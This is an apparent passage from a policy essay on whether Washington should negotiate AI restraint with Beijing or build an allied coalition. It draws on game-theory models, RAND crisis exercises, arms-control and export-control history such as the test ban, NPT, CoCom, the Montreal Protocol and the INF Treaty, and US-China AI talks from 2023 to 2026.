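*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice facing Washington and Beijing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, each country can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but acceleration by either country harms both.

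Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Its expected gain is 2, a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2. If the shared loss from acceleration is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the shared loss is 3, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual acceleration can also last, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still prefers to do the same.

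At a cost of 1, promises of restraint achieve little unless something else, such as a penalty for breaking them, changes the payoffs. At a cost of 3, the two governments mainly need to agree about the danger and be able to see what the other is doing. Talks about risk could therefore do more than build goodwill. If they convinced both governments that the danger was large, each would want restraint for its own sake. Trump's Shenzhen warning about regulation suggests that Washington is not yet convinced.

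In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model such a race between two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, companies that care only about profit hold back without any agreement. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that stops holding back can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

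A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent and leaves each company unsure whether its rival will ever stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Very fast detection removes this problem.

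Fudenberg and Koh think both models might also apply to the United States and China. If so, trust between the two governments matters a great deal, and allies can do little to build it. A modest improvement in monitoring also might not lead quickly to restraint.

A leading country could instead offer its rival benefits for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. In this model, a wider lead does not necessarily make a bargain easier, whereas McGuire expects a wider American lead to make China more willing to bargain.

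The main weakness of these models for choosing between the routes is that they leave out allies. Abraham and colleagues include two countries, and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also concentrates on the United States and China. Such a model can represent a coalition only indirectly, for instance as an improvement in the American chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, though they acknowledge that real governments may not. They add that coming second could be better than coming first, which would remove much of the reason to race.

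### How large a group can hold together

Research on environmental treaties covers larger groups. No outside authority can enforce a treaty between governments, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay, and the others must be willing to punish cheaters. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) found that such agreements can do little good when many countries share the protected resource.

For example, suppose that complying with a treaty costs a country 4 and gives every member, including itself, a benefit of 1. If five countries comply, each receives 5, for a net gain of 1. If one cheats, the other four can stop complying until the cheat makes amends by complying alone for a time. During that time the four still receive 1 each, so they lose nothing by punishing the cheat. With ten members, each has a net gain of 6 when all comply. The cheat then knows that the other nine would rather forgive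 it, because each would receive only 1 while they suspended their compliance.

The punishment fails in the larger group because its members would lose too much by carrying it out. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small. The number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the problem, and for some problems it is fewer than three.

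This favours a small agreement over a large one if each member must do a lot. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would at least avoid the difficulty of having many members. But the countries in the example are all alike, while real countries differ enormously in AI. Most have little frontier computing power to restrain, so their cheating would do limited harm. A single supplier of essential chipmaking machines could do much more damage to a coalition's export controls by leaving.

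The economist William Nordhaus found in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those that cut emissions very little. Small trade penalties on outsiders could support a large coalition that cuts them much more. According to *Potential challenges to a climate club*, from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Nordhaus prefers a uniform tariff on everything that non-members sell to members, which a country can escape by joining. The tariff also raises revenue for the members, which makes the threat easier to believe than one that hurts the countries making it. The Niskanen Center doubts that the members could easily agree on the carbon price they would all have to adopt.

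Amodei's proposed coalition resembles a climate club, with access to chips and AI models as the benefit of membership. It might attract countries that want American technology and can accept the conditions. But refusing to sell chips costs members' own companies money, so members may be less willing to do it than to collect a tariff.

The comparison works less well for China. A penalty encourages a country to comply only if complying ends the penalty. If the United States intends to withhold advanced chips whatever China does about safety, it cannot also use them to reward China for being safe. Sheehan and Singer deliberately give up this bargaining tool, while McGuire's plan relies on limits on American AI as the reward instead.

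### Inspections that reveal too much

Two countries may both want a limit and still fail to agree on how to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a state that could build weapons secretly and a rival that wants to be sure it does not. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements:

- Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, because the rival would probably notice it.
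- Monitoring must not reveal so much else that the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.

Inspectors checking whether a state is complying may also learn how to attack a base, or recruit spies there. If they learned only whether the state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state could open more sites until its rival was satisfied.

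Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their findings to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in negotiations during the interwar period and the Cold War. Together with Iraq, the arms races in these periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

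The problem is worst when a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when the inspected state keeps other secrets in the same place. For example, inspectors checking a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs have to visit a few large plants, while those checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could have to enter many military bases.

AI has features of both cases. The largest data centres are few and easy to spot, but one building can hold commercial secrets, government work and ordinary business. The same chips can also run both harmless and dangerous models. A limit on computing power would probably be easier to verify than a limit on what models can do. Either limit would be easier to verify if inspectors had technical methods that could confirm compliance without exposing everything else. China's secrecy makes the problem harder, although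 American companies and intelligence agencies would also object to Chinese inspectors.

Verification is easiest among allies because they have less to fear from one another's inspections, but they also have the least reason to worry about one another's cheating. Allies could still help monitor China from outside. Coe and Vaynman found that a state can do without inspectors if its own intelligence is good enough relative to the other side's temptation to cheat. A coalition that shared intelligence might meet this standard more often than the United States would alone.

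### An illustration: detection and punishment

Suppose a government gains g if it cheats without being caught and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of detection is d. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)g − dL, which is negative when d is greater than g/(g + L).

If the gain from cheating (g) and the loss if caught (L) are both 10, the chance of detection (d) must be above 0.50 to deter cheating. If L rises to 30, a chance above 0.25 is enough. Allies could raise L by agreeing to punish cheating together, and an agreement with China on access could raise d.

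But the routes could also interfere with each other. If allied pressure led China to refuse inspectors and d fell from 0.40 to 0.20, cheating would be China's better option even at a loss of 30. The United States also cannot threaten penalties it already imposes, so strict chip controls may leave it with fewer penalties to add if China breaks an agreement.

For AI, the gain from secretly building a much stronger system could be far larger than 10. If g were 90 and L stayed at 30, the required chance of detection would be 0.75. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that detection might come too late, after the new system had made its owner hard to punish. It assumes that the allies would carry out their threat, which Barrett's work gives some reason to doubt, and that nobody would punish an innocent country by mistake. It also covers only one government, whereas China would want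 to know what would stop the United States from cheating.

### Crisis exercises

Crisis exercises use real people in place of the models' imaginary players. RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as senior US officials and advise the president during an emergency. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each session lasted two hours.

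The scenario most relevant to the choice between negotiating with China and building a coalition is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. In the version described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

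Participants disagreed about what to do with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who put more weight on safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Their positions depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which also decides the outcome in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge this quickly. Without that ability, officials might choose between confronting China and negotiating with it based on a company's claim about its own product.

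Other exercises show how little can be arranged once a crisis has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario wanted a detailed response plan, stronger infrastructure and the ability to analyze AI and cyberattacks quickly, all in place beforehand. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments needed one another's help with cross-border risks but negotiated too slowly to get it in time. They also depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. The paper recommends international arrangements that governments can activate quickly. These findings are a reason for the United States to settle emergency procedures in advance with both allies and China, whichever it approaches first.

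RAND has also run exercises about a disaster that starts by accident. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Because the designers of an exercise choose the crisis, the results don't show how likely such an event is. Girven says the purpose of the series is preparation rather than prediction.

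The exercises are least informative about how China would respond to an American offer. In "Two Moonshots", China's decision to race is scripted. In CSIS's July 2026 exercise, *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played the United States and an AI agent played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That may make it a realistic attacker, but past attacks are a poor guide to whether Chinese leaders would accept inspections or keep a promise.

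## What nuclear arms control, export-control clubs and the ozone treaty show

Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, military technology and the ozone layer. Unlike models and exercises, these cases show how real rivals and allies behaved, but five cases are too few to establish a rule.

| Case | Who negotiated first | Who joined later | How members checked compliance | What went wrong |
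|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | More than 100 countries, but not China or France | Each country monitored the others from a distance | Testing continued underground, and China and France kept testing in the atmosphere |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it | Most of the world, with China and France in 1992 | International inspectors visited countries without nuclear weapons | India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and North Korea left |
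| CoCom, 1949 to 1994 | The United States and its European allies | Japan and the rest of NATO except Iceland | Each government policed its own exporters | Smuggling, false declarations and many exceptions |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mainly industrialised countries, including the Soviet Union | Almost every country, with China in 1991 | Governments reported data, and scientists measured the air | Illegal production and trade |
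| INF Treaty, 1987 | NATO agreed a position, then Washington bargained with Moscow | The Soviet Union's successor states | Inspectors visited missile sites and factories | The United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019 |

### Agreements that began between rivals

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the talks soon got stuck on verification. Washington insisted on inspections, while Moscow wanted to agree on the treaty first and inspections later. The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. They resumed in 1961 but stalled over the same dispute.

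The three governments eventually avoided this problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without entering one another's territory. Underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, stayed legal. Negotiators in Moscow settled the text in ten days in July 1963.

China and France refused to sign. China was close to having a bomb and saw the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, calls the treaty a public-health success because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere. It also says the treaty deepened the split between Moscow and Beijing.

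An agreement between the leading powers, then, did not restrain the next country to acquire the technology. This is less worrying for AI than it may seem, because China, the newcomer in 1963, is now one of the two leaders. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the world's frontier computing power. The newcomer would be a third country, or a company that caught up using published model weights.

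In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the superpowers wrote rules mainly for other countries. American and Soviet diplomats presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. Under the final treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections of their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, and the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to pursue disarmament.

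The negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alarmed several American allies. Washington dropped plans for a joint NATO nuclear force, which West Germany had hoped to share in and Moscow strongly opposed. West German, Italian and Japanese officials also feared that inspectors would learn their nuclear industries' commercial secrets. Washington met some of these concerns, for instance by accepting a role in the inspections for Euratom, western Europe's own nuclear agency. West Germany still did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan not until 1976. The alliances survived Washington's decision to negotiate with Moscow first, but bringing the allies into the treaty took years of reassurance.

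In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, host Sebastian Mallaby proposed a similar bargain for AI. The United States and China would agree that powerful open-weight models are too dangerous, then supply AI to any country that accepted the same limit. His guest, McGuire, pointed out that China did not join the NPT until 1992. He thought parts of the idea could work without selling China advanced chips.

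The bargain would also demand more of its sponsors than the NPT, under which Washington and Moscow kept their nuclear arsenals and asked other countries not to build any. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing would have to restrict its own companies before foreign ones.

### Before the Cuban Missile Crisis

As part of his case for pressure on China, McGuire writes that US-Russian nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. That is nearly true of treaties limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, but it leaves out a good deal.

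In December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the signatories inspect one another's stations at any time. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection there while resisting it in the test-ban talks. Antarctica was an easy case, since neither superpower had weapons or important secrets there. McGuire could also fairly reply that the treaty doesn't count as a US-Soviet nuclear negotiation, because it was an agreement among twelve countries about a continent.

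The superpowers and Britain also stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* records that the Soviet Union ended the informal moratorium in September 1961 and that the United States resumed testing two weeks later. Both superpowers had shown they could stop testing, but neither had made a commitment that was hard to abandon.

The 1963 test-ban treaty owed much to work done before the Cuban missile crisis. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and their governments presented a draft treaty in August 1962. The Soviet Union rejected both, then accepted a very similar ban a year later. The crisis probably helped change Soviet minds, although Atomic Archive credits public fear of radioactive fallout. Either way, the negotiators could finish in ten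 days because years of failed talks had shown them which tests they could monitor without inspectors. This is a good argument for starting technical talks with China before the politics are favourable.

McGuire himself said in the podcast that American and Soviet officials quietly cooperated on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Neither government wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use one of its weapons. Of the Cold War precedents, this is the closest to the narrow safety exchanges that Knight and Singer propose for AI.

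### CoCom, a club of allies

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the longest attempt by the United States and its allies to keep technology from a rival. Its members agreed on lists of the weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that they would not freely sell to communist countries. They decided unanimously under a gentlemen's agreement, and CoCom had no power to enforce their decisions.

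*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the club's early discipline to American aid. In 1949 the United States gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with eastern Europe totalled about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and Washington had lost most of its leverage.

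The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. Members could ask the others to approve a one-time sale of a listed item. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States pressed for the strictest rules, yet American companies accounted for about half of the exceptions.

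CoCom's controls on China show how quickly allies' restraint can weaken when the leading member changes its policy. Members at times restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union, but after President Richard Nixon began to improve relations with Beijing, they raced to enter the Chinese market. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how a Japanese company suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take computers as gifts on his visit to China in September 1972. CoCom did not approve, but by March 1975 its members had lifted 41 of the 42 extra restrictions on China, leaving only the one on computers. If Washington now offered Beijing chips in a bilateral deal, its partners would probably want to sell too.

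The Soviet Union stole much of what it could not buy. By the early 1980s about 1,000 agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, were collecting foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites a US Defense Department estimate that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later.

Companies in allied countries also broke the rules, most famously in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold four milling machines to a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links for $17.4 million. The two-storey machines could shape submarine propellers up to 30 feet across. They cut along nine axes at once, and CoCom prohibited the sale of machines with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that the machines had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned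 company, supplied the computer controllers and told its government that the controllers were for simpler equipment.

The Soviet Union installed the machines in Leningrad and used them to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a small trading company that had helped arrange it tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed the quieter submarines and traced them back to the sale. In neither account did a routine check uncover the sale. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy varied too widely to be useful, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

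Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered, according to Lind and Mastanduno, after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. One member's lax enforcement had made it costly for companies elsewhere to obey the rules. In a 1987 statement held by the Reagan Library, the White House blamed weak national export controls and said allied governments had to fix them. The members agreed to tighten their controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*, but each still relied on its own laws.

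Historians disagree about how much CoCom achieved. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked for all practical purposes. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They cite a 1978 estimate by the head of the Defense Department's export-control effort that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but they think the Soviet economy's inability to use foreign technology mattered more. For example, the managers of one Soviet chemical plant made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Chinese companies are far better than Soviet ones were at absorbing and improving foreign technology, so the same controls would probably gain less time against China.

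CoCom restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the talks that produced the test ban, the NPT and the INF Treaty. The Toshiba-Kongsberg scandal broke in the same year that Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty. This history supports the view of McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander that export controls and safety talks can coexist. But Chinese AI companies depend more on American chips than the Soviet military did on Western machines, so the controls may be a bigger grievance for Beijing than they were for Moscow.

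Mixing the two was harder. Some State Department officials wanted to relax export controls in return for Soviet concessions on arms. At other times, the US government tightened the controls to punish Soviet conduct. The allies objected to both, because they had agreed to the controls to deny the Soviet Union military technology, rather than to support American foreign policy in general. A US president who traded away allied chip controls for a Chinese promise on AI safety might meet the same objection.

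CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and in 1996 a larger group that included Russia set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members share information and a common control list, but each decides for itself what to sell. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has since obstructed updates to the list. Wider membership made the club more legitimate but less useful against a rival. Any AI coalition that hopes both to contain China and eventually to admit it faces the same problem.

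### The Montreal Protocol, a club that wanted new members

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Soviet Union signed it in 1987, as did Western countries. China did not join at first, but the members later drew it in.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2019) has separate articles on trade with non-members and on the special situation of developing countries. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals, and later products that contained them, from countries outside the agreement. Non-members that proved they followed the treaty's rules were exempt. China wanted to supply refrigerators to its own households and export them, so staying out of the treaty threatened a growing industry.

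The threat alone did not bring China in. China's government argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for the alternatives. In London in 1990, the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined, above all China and India. They also adopted an amendment, UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, which acknowledges that developing countries need "special provision". The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists three kinds of help: extra time to phase out some chemicals, money from the fund, and the transfer of cleaner technology. China joined in 1991, and by 1999 the protocol had 170 parties.

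Nobody can say how much of this was due to the trade limits and how much to the fund, but a country that complied benefited from both. It regained access to members' markets, as it would in a climate club, and received help with the cost. Amodei's coalition would demand political change from China, while the ozone treaty required changes only in China's chemical industry. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a country that gave up a powerful AI model might have no equally good replacement.

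### The dual-track decision and the INF Treaty

NATO's "dual-track" decision of 1979 is the best historical test of pressure combined with negotiation. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. President Jimmy Carter's administration saw little need for a new missile in response, because American long-range weapons already deterred an attack. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, feared that the SS-20 would weaken this deterrent and pressed NATO to act.

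*Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr 2009) contains American documents that show how the allies reached a compromise. West Germany would accept new missiles only if other NATO countries took some too. State Department officials thought West Germany also needed an arms-control offer as political "cover". British diplomats worried that negotiations would become an excuse not to deploy, while Norway's ambassador worried that deployment would get in the way of negotiations.

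On 12 December 1979 the NATO allies decided to deploy new missiles in Europe and to support US arms control talks with the Soviet Union. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979) sets out a plan to place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, while the United States would offer to negotiate equal limits. The talks would be bilateral, but a high-level allied group would follow them continuously, and NATO would reconsider how many missiles it needed in light of the results.

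At first the decision made relations worse. Burr reports that some officials in Moscow then felt they had nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union did two weeks later. Formal negotiations began only in November 1981. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if Moscow dismantled all of its own, an offer known as the zero option. Moscow wanted to count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side, which would have left no room for the new American missiles.

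In 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, tried to break the deadlock during a private walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart. He suggested that each side have 75 launchers in Europe and that the United States deploy no Pershing IIs. Neither government supported the idea. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reported that Moscow was relying on Western Europe's peace movement to stop the deployment. In November 1983 the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to accept the first Pershing IIs, and Soviet negotiators walked out 13 hours later.

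NATO kept deploying missiles, and the talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. That October he dropped the demand about British and French weapons. A year later he offered to remove all the missiles from Europe but keep 100 launchers in Asia. Japan objected, and in July 1987 he gave those up too. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, eight years after NATO's decision. It banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

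The allies also helped complete the deal. Five NATO countries that had agreed to host American missiles signed an agreement admitting Soviet inspectors, and West Germany promised to give up 72 shorter-range missile launchers that the treaty did not formally cover.

The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspectors first visited every declared site, 31 American and 133 Soviet, to check the numbers. Each side could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a limit that fell to ten by the end. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

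Each country also kept up to 30 inspectors outside a plant where the other had produced missiles that were now banned, and they checked the vehicles that left. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had assembled the banned SS-20 and now made the permitted SS-25. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the two missiles looked much alike from the outside. With inspectors at the gate, Moscow could keep using the factory and Washington could make sure that no banned missiles left it.

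The right to inspect under the INF treaty expired in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. US intelligence later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, these tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that Trump had also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit, and that his announcement of the withdrawal seemed to surprise NATO allies. Russian officials had complained for years that neighbours such as China could build missiles that Russia could not.

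*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) credits both NATO's unity and Gorbachev's arrival for the agreement. Without the new missiles, Moscow would have had little reason to give up its own. But the same pressure had led only to a Soviet walkout in 1983, and the Soviet position changed under a leader who wanted to reform a failing economy. A US government that followed McGuire's plan could increase the pressure on China, but it could not ensure that China had a leader like Gorbachev.

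NATO also said from the start what it would trade. McGuire would not negotiate over export controls and leaves the eventual limits on American AI vague, so Beijing would have less reason to think the pressure could end. And the missiles were fairly easy to give up, since Washington had not at first thought it needed them. Frontier AI is much more valuable to the United States.

### China's record on arms control

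McGuire also claims that China refuses serious arms control and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. The first part is largely right. China stayed out of the test ban, joined the NPT 24 years late and has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's record of keeping its promises is more mixed. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for machines that enrich uranium. Washington also penalised Chinese companies for selling missile technology to Pakistan despite Beijing's assurances. Atmospheric scientists traced much of an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2013 to eastern China, although China was supposed to have stopped making the chemical in 2010 under the ozone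 treaty.

On the other side, China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international inspection, and then tightened its export rules. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has accepted inspections under it. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says China now abides by the treaty's terms without having signed it. China has announced no nuclear test of any kind since 1996, although US officials have accused it of small secret ones. The illegal CFC emissions fell sharply after scientists exposed them and the Chinese government acted against producers.

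China's compliance on weapons-related exports was poor in the 1990s, but its record as a whole is more mixed. It has complied better when other countries could detect violations and when compliance did little to limit its military power. A limit on frontier AI might meet neither condition. China has also never agreed to limit its own main weapons, so there is no direct evidence of whether it would keep such a promise.

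### How AI differs from missiles and refrigerants

SS-20 missiles had no civilian use, so the Soviet economy lost nothing when the army destroyed them. An AI model, by contrast, can help a company write software and also help an attacker break into a bank. The closest parallel is CoCom's trouble with computers. In the 1980s the US Defense Department still wanted to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A limit on AI would also become harder to defend as the controlled capability became an everyday product.

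AI also changes much faster. McGuire says that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, they would double 24 times in the eight years between NATO's decision and the INF Treaty. CoCom usually reviewed its lists every three or four years, which would be far too slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol is a better example, because its members revised it in 1990 and four more times by 1999 as the science and the available substitutes improved. An AI agreement would need a similar but faster way to change its limits.

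Governments owned the missiles they promised to destroy, but private companies develop most frontier AI, so Washington and Beijing would have to turn any agreement into domestic rules and enforce them. The ozone treaty shows that governments can do this when the producers are few and can profit from alternatives. The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows that a few employees can do a lot of harm by breaking such rules for a modest sale.

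AI differs from missiles and CFCs mainly because software can be copied. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and watch workers cut them up or burn them. Deleting a model doesn't prove that no other copies exist, and copying a file leaves no trace like the fallout from a nuclear test or CFCs in the air. Chips and data centres are more like missile factories, so the older methods suit them better. Timing also matters more for software. The INF Treaty removed the SS-20s a decade after the first ones appeared, but an agreement could not recall a dangerous open-weight model that had already spread.

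## What US-China talks on AI have produced, 2023 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI at eight main meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. Six were summits between presidents, one was a round of trade talks, and the other, in Geneva in May 2024, was the only one solely about AI. Presidents can agree on a principle quickly, but officials have to work out details such as how to test a model or report an accident, and they have had little time together to do it.

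### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to start direct government talks on AI, but they set no agenda. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to talk about AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. His job was managing relations with the United States, so he could state China's position on AI but was poorly placed to compare methods of testing AI systems.

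The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and how each government was handling them, while the Chinese wanted relief from US technology restrictions and a central role for the United Nations. The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting, neither of which recorded a new commitment. In these accounts, the US said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI, and China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry.

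In August 2024 the two sides discussed holding a second round of talks, but it hadn't happened by the time Biden left office in January 2025. Cooperation at the United Nations went better. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. Both were easy to support because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding.

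The most important result of the Biden years came at a summit in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, but China had not stated it publicly before. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

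The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the systems used to detect an attack. A president who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be complying with it. The two governments did not set up any way to check compliance or any further talks on the subject. The statement is still useful because either government can cite it if the other appears to be automating its nuclear forces.

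### Busan and the use of rare earths

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, remove export controls on rare earths, and end retaliation against American chip companies. The Chinese account included AI among several areas with good prospects for cooperation, but the two sides arranged no talks on AI.

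The Busan talks matter mainly because they showed that China could win relief from an American export control without offering anything on AI safety. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronic products. After Beijing restricted exports of them, Washington agreed to suspend for a year a rule that would have extended US export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. If Beijing's main aim is to loosen US controls, restricting rare earth exports has served it better than safety talks have.

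### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed American interest in talks. The company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the danger.

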